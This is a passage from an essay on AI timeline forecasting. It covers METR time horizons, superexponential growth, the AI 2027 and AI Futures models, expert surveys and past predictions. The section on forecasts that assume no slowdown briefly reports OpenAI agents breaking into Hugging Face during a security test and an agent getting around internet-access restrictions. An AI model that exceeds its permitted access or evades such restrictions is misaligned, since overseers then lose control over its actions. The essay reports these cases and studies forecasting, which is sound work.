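METR's measurements are least reliable for the best systems, which matter most for forecasting. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those and estimated the rest. In May it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Measuring a 2,000-hour horizon directly would require tasks that each take a person about a year.

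With so few long tasks, small choices in the analysis affect the estimates. In March, METR (2026) removed a term in its fitting method that had made every curve slightly too flat, which lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 includes this correction, but it falls to about seven hours if METR leaves out the tasks it has published.

The fitted curve can also give a system a shorter time horizon when its performance improves. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, which flattens its curve and so lengthens its 50% horizon. When METR changed the data so that the system succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

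These errors affect the dates less than they affect the horizons. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, a factor of more than 11. Each factor of two moves the 2,000-hour date by one doubling time, so at 131 days per doubling the full interval moves it by 15 months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data allowing for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times never changed by more than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. An error that affects every task equally shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could be wrong if METR hired more skilled people for the longer tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test for.

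The same proportional increase in time horizon may also reflect different gains in capability at different points on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks which take people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading systems passed through most of the two-to-30-minute range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the apparent speed in those years may come from the scale. The scale can't explain all of the speed, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already above that range in early 2025, with a horizon of about an hour, and horizons doubled on average roughly every 100 days from then to Opus 4.6 a year later.

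It is harder to tell how far results on these tasks apply to other work. METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer. The people METR timed were also new to each task, and an employee who knew the project would be faster. Some work is worth handing over to AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time. A 2,000-hour horizon would not mean that AI could replace an employee for a year, because METR's tasks involve no managers, colleagues or changing instructions.

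### Growth that speeds up

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in each equal period. In superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the next doubling of the time horizon takes four months and each later one takes 10% less. The time for n doublings is then:

4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + ... + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 40 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, and the horizon becomes infinite at the end of it.

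| Doublings | Horizon, starting from 12 hours | Months at a constant rate | Months if each doubling takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 384 hours | 20 | 16 |
| 10 | 6 working years | 40 | 26 |
| 20 | 6,300 working years | 80 | 35 |
| 30 | 6.4 million working years | 120 | 38 |

The AI Futures Project argues that an infinite horizon is possible. If AI systems eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, the horizon as METR defines it has no upper limit.

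Kokotajlo supports this with a simple model of two workers. Suppose a person scores 10 points for each hour spent on a project, and an AI scores 20 points immediately and then 8 points an hour. The person catches up after 10 hours, when both have 100 points, so the AI's horizon is 10 hours. If the AI improves to 9 points an hour, its horizon is 20 hours, and at 9.5 points it is 40. At 10 points the person never catches up. Steady improvement in the AI's hourly rate therefore makes its horizon grow faster and faster until it becomes infinite.

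In the comments on the AI Futures Project's model, a physicist disputed the idea of an infinite horizon with Kokotajlo. The physicist argued that any computer is finite, and that an AI needs only a horizon longer than a human career to be superhuman. Chess programs surpassed grandmasters long ago and have kept improving without solving infinitely long puzzles. Kokotajlo agreed that both people and AI get diminishing returns from extra time, but thought his model gave the same qualitative result with curved lines. He also thought it reasonable to assume exponential growth and set a lower target horizon. The disagreement matters less for forecasting if those who reject an infinite horizon think a month-long one is enough.

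Past data do not clearly favour superexponential growth. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data for systems released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic one, which is superexponential and becomes infinite at a finite date. Growth has been faster since 2024, but AI companies' spending on reinforcement learning could also explain that.

### The dispute over AI 2027's model

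The timelines model that accompanied *AI 2027* relied partly on this assumption. It forecast when a company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that is as good as the company's best programmer and can run in many fast copies. One version of the model extrapolated METR's horizons. With median inputs, it gave January 2027 if the horizons grew superexponentially and September 2028 if they grew exponentially.

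In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long criticism of the model and its code. A central complaint was that the superexponential curve becomes infinite on the same date whatever the horizon is today. In the example above, an AI with a horizon of one second would still reach an infinite horizon in 40 months. It would reach 2,000 hours only 15 months after an AI that starts at 12 hours, a horizon 43,200 times longer. If each doubling took a constant four months, the gap would be five years. If a forecast barely depends on how capable AI is today, measurements of that capability do little to support it.

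titotal also objected that the curve did not match METR's historical data and that the authors had given only thin arguments for it. Running the example backwards illustrates the mismatch. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of somewhere between half a second and three seconds. If each earlier doubling took longer in the same proportion, growth from there to 12 hours would have needed 11 to 15 years, but it took seven. Reducing the speed-up from 10% to 5% per doubling gives seven to nine years, which is much closer, but it also postpones the infinite horizon from 40 months to 80. A constant doubling time of five or six months fits the same two points, so they can't settle which curve is right.

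Replying for the authors, Lifland accepted that the model contained mistakes but still thought superexponential growth plausible, because an AI that can do everything people can should have no finite horizon. titotal's objection, however, concerns the curve's shape over the next few years. Even if the horizon must eventually become infinite, its growth could stay close to exponential until well after it passed every level that matters for the forecast.

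The authors later found other faults that made the model predict progress too fast. It assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would improve twice as fast forever, although new ideas get harder to find. A bug also exaggerated how much AI would help before it reached the superhuman-coder level. With Lifland's median inputs, their replacement model gave a date of December 2031, almost five years later than the superexponential version of the old one. About two of those years came from AI speeding up research less in the new model.

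### The AI Futures Model

The replacement is the AI Futures Model, which the group released in December 2025. It tracks effective compute, which is the amount of computation used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of its software. A company that uses ten times as much computation and software three times as efficient has 30 times the effective compute. The model runs in three stages:

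1. **Coding.** Effective compute grows as the leading company adds computers and researchers. Better AI then speeds up the coding, which improves the software and raises effective compute further. The stage ends with Automated Coder.
2. **Research taste.** Faster coding lets the company run more experiments, but it still has to choose good ones. The group calls this skill research taste. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher at it and can take over AI research entirely.
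3. **Self-improvement.** AI systems improve their own successors until they reach superintelligence or progress runs short of computing power.

In the last stage, much depends on whether research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI takes six months to double the speed of research for the first time. If each later doubling takes 70% as long as the one before, as the AI 2027 model roughly assumed, ten doublings take about 19 months. If each takes 20% longer than the one before, which is what research taste alone produces with the new model's median inputs, ten take 13 years. The doublings get faster in 38% of simulations, but the full model also includes growth in computing power, so progress can be quick in the rest too.

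The group uses Monte Carlo sampling to get a probability distribution from the model. It acknowledges that data support only some of the inputs and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Current time horizon and doubling time | METR's data, with a judgement about which period to use |
| Future growth in computers and staff | Projections from past growth |
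| Horizon needed for Automated Coder | Judgement |
| Whether horizon doublings speed up, and how much | Judgement, with little data |
| How fast AI's research taste improves | Judgement, informed by how fast AI has improved at other skills |

Estimates of the time horizon required for Automated Coder differ widely. Kokotajlo originally thought it would need an 80% time horizon of three years, while Lifland's estimate was about 125 years. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had lowered his requirement to one year because he was so impressed by Opus 4.6. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

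Horizons of one year and 125 years are seven doublings apart, which is 28 months at a constant four months per doubling. But if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, starting from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon, those seven doublings take less than seven months, because doubling times have already shrunk by the time the horizon reaches one year. The disagreement over the required horizon therefore matters less if doublings speed up. According to METR's list of limitations, varying the assumption about speeding up can move the model's date for Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

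The forecasters also adjust the results. In December 2025 Lifland's inputs gave a median of late 2030 for Automated Coder, and he moved it to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the AI 2027 model's output, and that adjustment turned out to be in the right direction. Kokotajlo kept his median but widened the distribution on both sides.

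A much simpler model than the AI Futures Model gives a similar forecast. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters instead of 33, and its median date for AI to automate more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. This suggests that a forecast of the early 2030s does not depend on the larger model's details about coding and research taste, but both models assume that computing power and algorithms will continue to improve quickly.

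### Uplift and revenue

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had come to see the time horizon as a weak basis for dating Automated Coder, because nobody knows what horizon would be enough, or whether any finite horizon would be. It added two other ways to date the milestone and prefers the one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

In the simplest version, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess doubled every five months, and that Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that puts Automated Coder at about May 2028.

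Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the full model's median figure, delays the forecast by less than four months. The estimate of current uplift matters more. Anthropic's employees put it at about 4 in a survey, which would bring Automated Coder forward to September 2027. Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound is 1.04, which gives spring 2030, but it comes from a METR study whose results METR thought were too low. Programmers may overestimate how much AI helps them, and Kokotajlo's own estimate of 2 is a compromise between sources that disagree. Using uplift avoids much of the problem of choosing a target, but uplift is harder to measure than the time horizon.

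Revenue is easier to observe. In December 2025 the group noted that the leading AI companies earned about $20 billion a year and that this was growing by a factor of 4.1 annually. If that continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. No previous industry has kept growing like this, and a company could also earn more without improving its AI, by devoting more of its computers to customers. The August model relates revenue to capability rather than to time. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. In past data, revenue rose tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters still have to guess what revenue would correspond to Automated Coder.

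All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident as a result. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the inputs and the methods share most of the model's other assumptions. The group also acknowledged that its members might have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his inputs for it. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster on the project, thought the model was too confident. With his inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030, which he reduced to 60%.

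### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

The August update also made clear that the forecasts are conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible, without being slowed by, for example, government intervention. Previously, the group's documentation had implied that the forecasts allowed for such delays, while some of the forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none.

OpenAI's decisions to pause training in the same months are examples of what the condition excludes. In July, its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks, and in *Path to Astra* OpenAI wrote that it had kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September, an agent in another training run got around restrictions on internet access.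 According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI then said that it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and other uses in which they operate tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

A two-week pause hardly matters when the choice of trend line alone moves a date by more than two years. An open-ended pause could matter a great deal, though the date of Automated Coder depends on whichever company is ahead, and a competitor might continue. An unconditional forecast therefore has to include an estimate of how likely a serious slowdown is. Halstead's 60% by January 2030 is an unconditional forecast only if that likelihood is zero. If there were a 25% chance of a slowdown that would reduce the 60% to 30%, the overall probability would be 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 30%,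 or about 53%.

### New evidence in late 2026

In early November 2026, METR released a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports its conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. This feedback, which the AI Futures Model assumes, is a reason to expect earlier dates than a constant doubling time gives. But Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the evidence on how long the acceleration might continue.

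Later in the month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but AI did worse at work that needs judgement. When METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Choosing what to test is part of research taste, so AI could automate coding well before it automates research. In that case, a forecaster who extrapolates from coding alone would expect the later stages too soon.

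Data from inside the companies support the same conclusion. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real research at OpenAI and Google is much messier than METR's tasks, and that AI can complete only much shorter tasks in that research. He finds that from June to October 2026, the length of tasks that OpenAI's systems complete with 80% success in the company's own work grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. That is a short period, and Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable figures. A constant gap between benchmark tasks and real work would delay the forecast dates by a fixed number of doublings. Naam thinks the gap is growing, in which case METR's doubling time is too short for forecasting when AI will be able to do real research.

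## What surveys of experts and forecasters measure

A survey collects judgements from hundreds or thousands of people, whereas a trend model depends on the judgement of the few who choose its inputs. The survey's organisers combine the answers into one distribution, which news reports often reduce to a single year. That year depends on how the organisers worded the question and combined the answers, as well as on what the respondents believe.

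### From many answers to one distribution

AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, asks about dates in two ways. In the "fixed-probabilities" framing, respondents name the year by which a milestone will be feasible with a given probability, such as 50%. In the "fixed-years" framing, they give the probability that it will be feasible by a given year. Either way, each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that an analyst must fit a continuous distribution to each person's answers and then combine the distributions, and that both steps involve judgement.

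Suppose a respondent gives a milestone a 10% chance within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 35% within 40. She has not said when the chance reaches 50%, so the analyst has to estimate that date by fitting a curve to her answers. A straight line through her last two points reaches 50% after 60 years. A curve with the same chance of success every year reaches it after about 65, and one that levels off at 45% never reaches it.

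The second step can change the range even more. Take two invented respondents, Anna and Ben, who expect transformative AI at very different times.

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2028 | 2032 | 2040 |
| Ben | 2040 | 2060 | 2100 |
| Median answer | 2034 | 2046 | 2070 |
| Average of the two distributions | 2029 | 2040 | 2090 |

With only two people, the median answer in each column is the midpoint between their two years. To average the distributions, the analyst instead averages their probabilities for each year. By 2040, Anna gives 90% and Ben 10%, which averages to 50%. By 2029, Anna gives 20% and Ben almost 0%, which averages to about 10%. By 2090, Anna gives 100% and Ben 80%, which averages to 90%. The range from 10% to 90% is therefore 61 years with this method, compared with 36 years with the median answers.

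The difference between the median and the average grows when one camp is larger. If 60 people share Anna's view and 40 share Ben's, the median answers are Anna's, with a 90% chance by 2040, and Ben's 40 have no effect on them. The averaged distribution does not reach 90% until 2085. The average is the better choice for someone who has no idea which camp is right. The median describes the typical respondent, and a few careless or extreme answers cannot move it far.

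### Disagreement and uncertainty

An averaged distribution can be wide because each person is unsure or because people disagree. Its variance is the sum of the two:

total variance = average variance within each person's distribution + variance between people's mean years

If one forecaster expects AI in 2040 and another in 2060, each with a standard deviation of 10 years, the variance within each forecast is 10², or 100. Each expected year is 10 years from the average of 2050, so the variance between the forecasts is also 100. The total variance is 200, which gives a standard deviation of about 14 years.

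Real experts show a similar split. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that uncertainty within individual experts and disagreement between them each accounted for roughly half of the variation in forecasts across all its questions. For example, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of hard problems in mathematics. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or higher and another quarter at about 30% or lower.

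People who disagree can compare their reasons, and may find that one of them knows something the others don't or has read the question differently. Comparing reasons achieves little if everyone says 60% because nobody knows how hard the remaining problems are.

A survey that asks only for each person's best guess doesn't measure how uncertain each person is. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out how wide that uncertainty can be. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195, and Lifland gave the same probabilities for 2028 and 2165.

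### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known AI Impacts question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 survey, defines HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to ignore any advantage that comes just from being human, such as being eligible for jury service, and to assume that science continues without disruption.

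AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist by 2042, compared with 2047 in the 2023 survey.

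The first survey was much smaller. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports 352 responses, from 21% of the researchers contacted. The table also shows the answers to a question about automating every occupation.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that machines could do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
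| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The HLMI date barely changed in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the next 14 months. The questions stayed almost identical, but AI Impacts expanded its invitations from two venues to six over those 14 months, so the respondents changed as well as the circumstances. Respondents gave the 2042 date 21 months before AI Impacts published it, and before the rapid growth in time horizons during 2025 and early 2026.

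### How the wording changes the date

In December 2024, the same survey gave dates of 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for the automation of all occupations, a gap of 56 years. The second question asks when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions concern what is feasible, not what employers would do. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first.

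AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, so differences between respondents cannot explain such a large gap. Portfolio reports that the organisers do not know why the gap is so large but think the definitions and wording may account for part of it. Perhaps "every task" makes researchers think about progress in AI, while "every occupation" makes them think about how hard particular jobs would be to automate. As in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment on Poland, the two groups' combined answers cannot both be right.

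Researchers can give similarly inconsistent answers when one question fixes the year and another fixes the probability. A researcher might name 2045 as the year when the chance reaches 50%, but say 30% when asked for the chance by 2046. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the early surveys showed that framing affected answers, so the later ones kept every version of the questions and reported the differences.

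The same survey gives a forecast of 2042 or 2098, depending on which of the two questions is used. That 56-year gap is about eleven times the five-year shift in the HLMI date between the last two surveys. The change over time is more informative because it compares answers to the same question, and both dates have moved earlier in each survey since 2022. Even so, the *FAQ* says there is little reason to consider the forecasts highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

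### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, described by Murphy and colleagues, asks its members new questions every month. Members include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the industry, along with about 60 superforecasters, who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, and a sample of the public. Because the same people stay on the panel, its organisers can see when individuals change their minds, whereas the AI Impacts surveys mostly compare different groups of people.

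Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from April and May 2026. The panel counted as AGI a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- It costs at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

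The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that such a system existed. Assuming that this would happen, the experts gave a median year of 2050, and the superforecasters gave 2047.

The 2050 date is conditional on the panel reaching agreement this century, and there is a 20% chance that it won't, so 2050 is not the year by which experts give AGI even odds. Multiplying each conditional probability by 80% roughly corrects for this.

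| Year | Chance of agreement by then, if it comes before 2100 | Implied overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 is 0.5. If the conditional chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, that happens in about 2057. The superforecasters also gave a median of 80%, and their forecasts imply an overall chance of about 40% by 2047.

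This correction is only approximate, because the 80% and the 50% are medians of separate answers and may come from different people. Three invented experts show what can go wrong:

| Expert | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Second | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Third | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

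Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median of the experts' overall chances is 20%. If the second and third experts swapped their answers about 2050, the median overall chance would be 40%, the same as the product of the medians. Multiplying the medians works when the experts who think AGI most likely also expect it soonest. That seems plausible for the real panel, but checking it requires the individual answers.

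The question is also about what panellists will agree on, and they could reach agreement years after the technology arrives. It is easy to confuse the panel's judgement with the outcome itself. In an earlier round, the average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose one scenario as the closest match to the state of AI in 2030. The institute's report first presented this figure as the scenario's probability, and its staff corrected the wording after criticism. A forecaster could be certain that 23% of the panel will choose a scenario and still think it the wrong description.

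Another of the panel's questions, closer to transformative AI, asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. On average, experts gave a 24% chance of an impact on the level of agriculture and an 11% chance of a greater one, for a total of 35%. That is well above the 20% chance implied for AGI by 2039, though one figure is an average and the other comes from medians. The experts may also expect AI to transform society without meeting every part of the AGI definition.

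The panel expects slower progress than METR's trend implies. Its median expert gave even odds that by 2030 an AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median superforecaster gave 2028, and the median member of the public gave 2037. When the survey began, the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, so reaching eight hours would take 2.4 doublings. Even on the slowest of METR's three trend lines, at 196 days per doubling, that would happen in August 2027 if 80% horizons grow at the same rate as 50% horizons. The experts therefore either expected a slowdown or gave the trend little weight.

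### Who answers, and about what

Surveying only one community can shift the range of forecasts and make it look narrower than the range of expert opinion. The *Survey of AI safety leaders* polled 59 people attending a meeting about existential risks in February 2026, and their median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. A commenter noted that people who worry about present-day AI but do not expect AGI soon were unlikely to attend. An older, widely cited survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had a similar problem. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of its 170 respondents were leading AI experts, while 72 came from a conference on AGI.

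AI Impacts avoids this by inviting everyone it can reach at the chosen venues, but most do not reply. If the 10% who reply give an average chance of 50% by some year, and the other 90% would have said 40%, the average for the whole group is 41%. A low response rate can distort the result a great deal, but only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarmism. AI Impacts answers that its invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of extinction or a similar disaster, 5%, as everyone else. This is good evidence about the risk question, but it does not show whether people who expect advanced AI soon were more likely to reply. The evidence on timing suggests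 a bias towards later dates. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI earlier than others and were less likely to respond. In the latest survey, staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds researchers to invite.

Differing definitions widen the range instead, because they can make people who expect the same events seem to disagree. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, in which 22.3% said that AGI already existed. The poll required only that a system match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is much stricter but also varies, since a footnote in the institute's post describes AGI as exceeding the best human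 performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

The panel's implied date for even odds of AGI is about 2057, compared with 2042 for HLMI in the AI Impacts survey, and the definitions do not explain why the panel's date is later. HLMI must also do physical work and be cheaper than people, so it should take longer than the panel's AGI. The panel also answered more than a year later, after rapid progress, which should have made its date earlier. Part of the gap may come from the panel's requirement that most members agree, and from the AI Impacts respondents' assumption that nothing would disrupt science. The rest presumably comes from who answered, how the organisers combined the answers, and the same sensitivity to wording that separates 2042 from 2098.

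## How past forecasts of AI have turned out

Nobody can yet tell whether forecasts of transformative AI in the 2030s are accurate, but people have been predicting human-level AI since 1950, and some of their dates have passed. Recent forecasters have also made predictions only a year or two ahead, which are easier to check.

### Sixty years of predicted dates

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 257 predictions about AI that two researchers at the Singularity Institute had found by searching the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities, and Stuart Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He used the midpoint if the predictor had given a range, and the named year if the predictor had given a year with a 50% chance. For phrases such as "within thirty years", he had to judge whether the predictor meant a range or an end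 date. AI Impacts notes in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* that this procedure could place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart, although the people who say them probably mean much the same.

The predicted dates often differed by 50 years. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive 16 to 25 years later, which accounted for 34% of the predictions Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts and 39% of the rest. They concluded that experts did no better than anyone else. They had expected poor results because experts tend to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, and someone who predicts AI in 25 years doesn't find out quickly.

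They also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", a suggestion that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so the evidence did not support it.

The comparison between experts and non-experts contained an error. In *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, AI Impacts reported that the data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of another basis, such as a model or a philosophical argument. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, and Kurzweil and Good each appeared in both groups. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and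 pointed out that it had been possible only because the data were public.

Armstrong then compared four groups that AI Impacts had sorted by field.

| Group | Predicted AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, but the table does not show which was most accurate. People who expect AGI soon are probably more likely to work on it. People who make public statements may also be unusual, since AI Impacts found that they gave dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys.

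Armstrong and Sotala also found in 2012 that the 15 predictions that had already failed had named dates about as far ahead as the whole collection did. They inferred that newer predictions probably suffered from the same faults. AI Impacts disputes this in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, because predictions of nearer dates fail first. For example, if in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000 one person predicted AI in ten years, another in 20 and another in 30, then by the end of 2010 all three ten-year predictions would have failed, but only two of the 20-year predictions and one of the 30-year ones. The failed predictions would be shorter on average than the full set, even though the mix of predictions never changed. If the failures and the whole collection instead look alike, newer predictions must include fewer long ones than older predictions did.

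AI Impacts also compared old and new predictions. Those made before and after 2000 placed AI a similar number of years away, although the six from before 1980 were unusually optimistic. A forecaster can reasonably keep saying "about 20 years" as time passes, so this similarity doesn't prove that forecasters would say it whatever happened. For example, someone who thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't already arrived, will always give a median 20 years away.

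The follow-up study, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), repeated the mistaken claim about experts but added five case studies. One was the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers expected significant advances from a summer's work. Armstrong and colleagues judged that this would have seemed the most reliable forecast available at the time, yet it was wildly wrong. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outside critic of the field, was far more accurate. A reader who used credentials to choose between the two would have trusted the wrong forecast.

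In another case study, volunteers assessed the predictions in Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They found his record surprisingly good but his own assessment of it very inaccurate.

### What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote what he thought would happen in 2022, then assumed it had happened and wrote 2023, and continued this way to 2026. He expected the real world to diverge quickly from the story. Collier (2026) reviewed with him how the predictions turned out in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

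| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| In 2023, AI earns enough to recoup training costs within about a year | Right |
| By 2024, the United States and China fight over chips with export controls | Right, but the controls came in late 2022 |
| In 2025, developers get better answers by having AI work for longer, often in teams of AI systems | Right |
| In 2026, AI assistants become useful for serious work | Right |
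| In 2025, AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts | Early: an AI did this in 2022 |
| Training on games produces the AI agents of 2025 and 2026 | Wrong: companies used coding, mathematics and web research |
| In 2024, new factories ease the chip shortage | Wrong |
| In 2024, hype about AI fades and chatbots gain users more slowly | Wrong |
| By 2026, AI propaganda and censorship divide the internet into separate territories | Wrong, as far as anyone can tell |

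The successes include the progression from systems that predict text to chatbots, then to systems that reason in writing, and then to agents. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had asked at each point what the obvious next step was, and had been somewhat lucky with the years. But according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the chip controls and the Diplomacy result came earlier than in the story, and the chip factories came later.

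Kokotajlo's largest miss was on propaganda. He expected political groups to use AI to shape opinion so effectively that people would retreat into separate online worlds. He now thinks he was probably wrong, but he is unsure how large the effect has been because those who run propaganda campaigns do not publish their results. When nobody can measure an outcome, a forecaster may never find out how far off the prediction was.

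*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades 35 of the story's predictions for 2022 to 2024. The grader judged 19 completely right, nine ambiguous or partly right, and seven wrong. The share that were completely right fell each year, from seven of nine for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024. Specific technical predictions were more accurate than predictions about society, and errors about what AI could do tended to be underestimates.

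These grades are approximate. The grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after comments from Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. Some of Kokotajlo's 35 predictions, such as "the hype is building", are hard to get wrong. But the grader rated every wrong prediction as more speculative than the expert consensus of 2021.

Because the story had no probabilities, nobody can check its calibration. It is also famous partly because it did well. If 20 people had each written a story with a 5% chance of doing this well by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of them did. Kokotajlo replied to critics that they should produce a scenario of their own from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. That is a fair test of his skill relative to other forecasters, but even the best available story may not be reliable enough to plan around.

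### Grading AI 2027

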